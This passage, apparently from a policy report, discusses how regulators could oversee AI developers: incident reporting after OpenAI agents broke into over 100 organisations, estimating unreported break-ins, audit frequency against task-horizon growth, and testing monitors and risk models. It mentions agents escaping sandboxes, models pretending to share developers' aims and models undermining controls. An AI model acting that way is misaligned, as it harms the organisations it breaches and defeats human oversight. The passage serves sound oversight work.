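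The report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI wrote to an address that the public uses for security tips, and staff found the email in a daily check about 36 hours later. The national bodies responsible for AI safety and cybersecurity did not hear about it for nine days. A single office that receives reports from AI companies might have saved most of that time, although the portal's staff would still have had to check the flaw.

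Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). This makes it hard for a regulator to estimate how many incidents are missing from a developer's reports. A second source would allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer reports 60 break-ins by its agents, and victims discover 10 on their own, 6 of which the developer also reported. The developer has then probably found about 60 per cent of all the break-ins, so the total is about 100.

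This calculation works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that a break-in the victim notices is no more likely than any other to be on the developer's list. Obvious break-ins are probably easier for both to notice, so the true total may be higher than the estimate. The regulator also needs enough victims who detect break-ins themselves. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by October, but if most of them learned of the break-ins from OpenAI, they can't serve as a second source.

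### A yearly audit

Suppose an auditor examines a developer once a year, as Illinois will require from 2028. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles three times between audits:

2^(12/4) = 2³ = 8

Agents that could complete a 16-hour task at one audit could complete a 128-hour task by the next. A person working eight hours a day would need two days for the first task and about three weeks for the second.

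The four-month rate comes from METR's tests of AI models on software tasks. Anthropic gave roughly that figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and UK AISI estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR's January 2026 analysis gave 89 days for models since 2024, but about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The choice of rate makes a large difference over a year.

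| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |

These are extrapolations, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so the trend may have changed by then. The measurements are also becoming less certain. METR's tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, and when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the runs.

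Eight times the task length also doesn't mean eight times the danger. An agent that can work for three weeks may be no better at escaping from a sandbox than one that can work for two days, or it may be able to plan an escape that the earlier agent could not. The time horizon doesn't show which is true.

How quickly an audit goes out of date depends on what it checked. A finding that every training run has a named person who can stop it may remain true however capable the models become, but if the auditor finds that no agent could get out of the test environment, a new model could make that false within weeks. Findings that depend on the models' capabilities therefore need a new audit whenever the developer trains a substantially more capable model, while others can wait for the yearly visit.

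Auditors could also audit more often. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow only about 1.7-fold between quarterly audits. But Apollo's pilot alone will last four months, so task length could double before its team finishes. An evaluator who stays in the company can follow these changes as they happen, much like the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic compares its own arrangement with this one.

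### What a regulator has to model

On one view, a regulator needs to understand how the developer manages safety, but not how neural networks work. It has to know who can stop a training run, which alerts reach those people and how long they take to respond. Leveson supports this view, as do Wahlström and Rollenhagen, by accepting that higher levels of control can work with simpler models of what they control.

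Such a model is simple enough for a small agency to hold, and it would reveal real defects. A regulator that asked who was responsible for responding to alerts, or how soon OpenAI informed the victims of a breach, could have found weaknesses without testing any AI model. It would first have to obtain the information. Carlucci and colleagues sorted the requirements they derived into those for which there was evidence, those that developers had violated and those that outsiders could not check. They propose demanding a specific disclosure for each requirement in the last group, which would give a regulator an initial list of questions.

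The opposing view is that a well-run safety process can still be based on a wrong model of the AI. When OpenAI's staff let the cyber test continue in June 2026, a regulator checking procedures might have recorded an alert, an investigation and a decision, all on the same day. The regulator would have needed some idea of what those agents might do next to see what was wrong with the decision.

The same limit applies to an evaluator with full access. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Even then, they would share Anthropic's blind spots unless they brought knowledge or tests that the company lacked. METR and Redwood did this for OpenAI when they found weaknesses in its monitoring.

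Few people outside the companies have the expertise for this. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to understand how a test can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. CNBC describes the main evaluators as a handful of small groups that are still getting established. An ordinary government agency has even less expertise. Services Australia's security staff took four days, including a weekend, to confirm a flaw in their own portal after reading OpenAI's description of it.

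Reading the evidence also takes computing power. OpenAI is using about 7,000 specialised chips and spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to help review some 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour. An outside team with access to all of that data could not observe much without comparable resources. OpenAI has promised Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests, so Apollo depends on OpenAI for these as well as for data.

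A regulator can narrow the task by examining the developer's claims one at a time. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. To test the claim that monitors would detect a model undermining its controls, they could plant examples of such behaviour and count how many the monitors catch. They need to understand the claim and what would refute it, which takes less knowledge than predicting everything the model might do. But they will miss any danger that neither they nor the developer has thought to make a claim about.

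Regulators can also test a developer's model of how its agents behave by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Bank regulators do this when they count the days on which a bank lost more than its risk model predicted. Suppose an AI developer predicts at most one serious violation in every 100,000 agent runs, and its logs show 20. The regulator can conclude that the developer's model is wrong, and that safeguards based on it may be too weak, without knowing why the agents misbehaved.

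This check also requires complete logs and someone other than the developer to count at least a sample of the violations. It works best for frequent, minor violations, because a regulator can't wait for repeated catastrophes to find out that a prediction was wrong. For rare, severe events, the regulator has to judge the developer's reasoning directly, and it needs people who understand the models well enough to do so.
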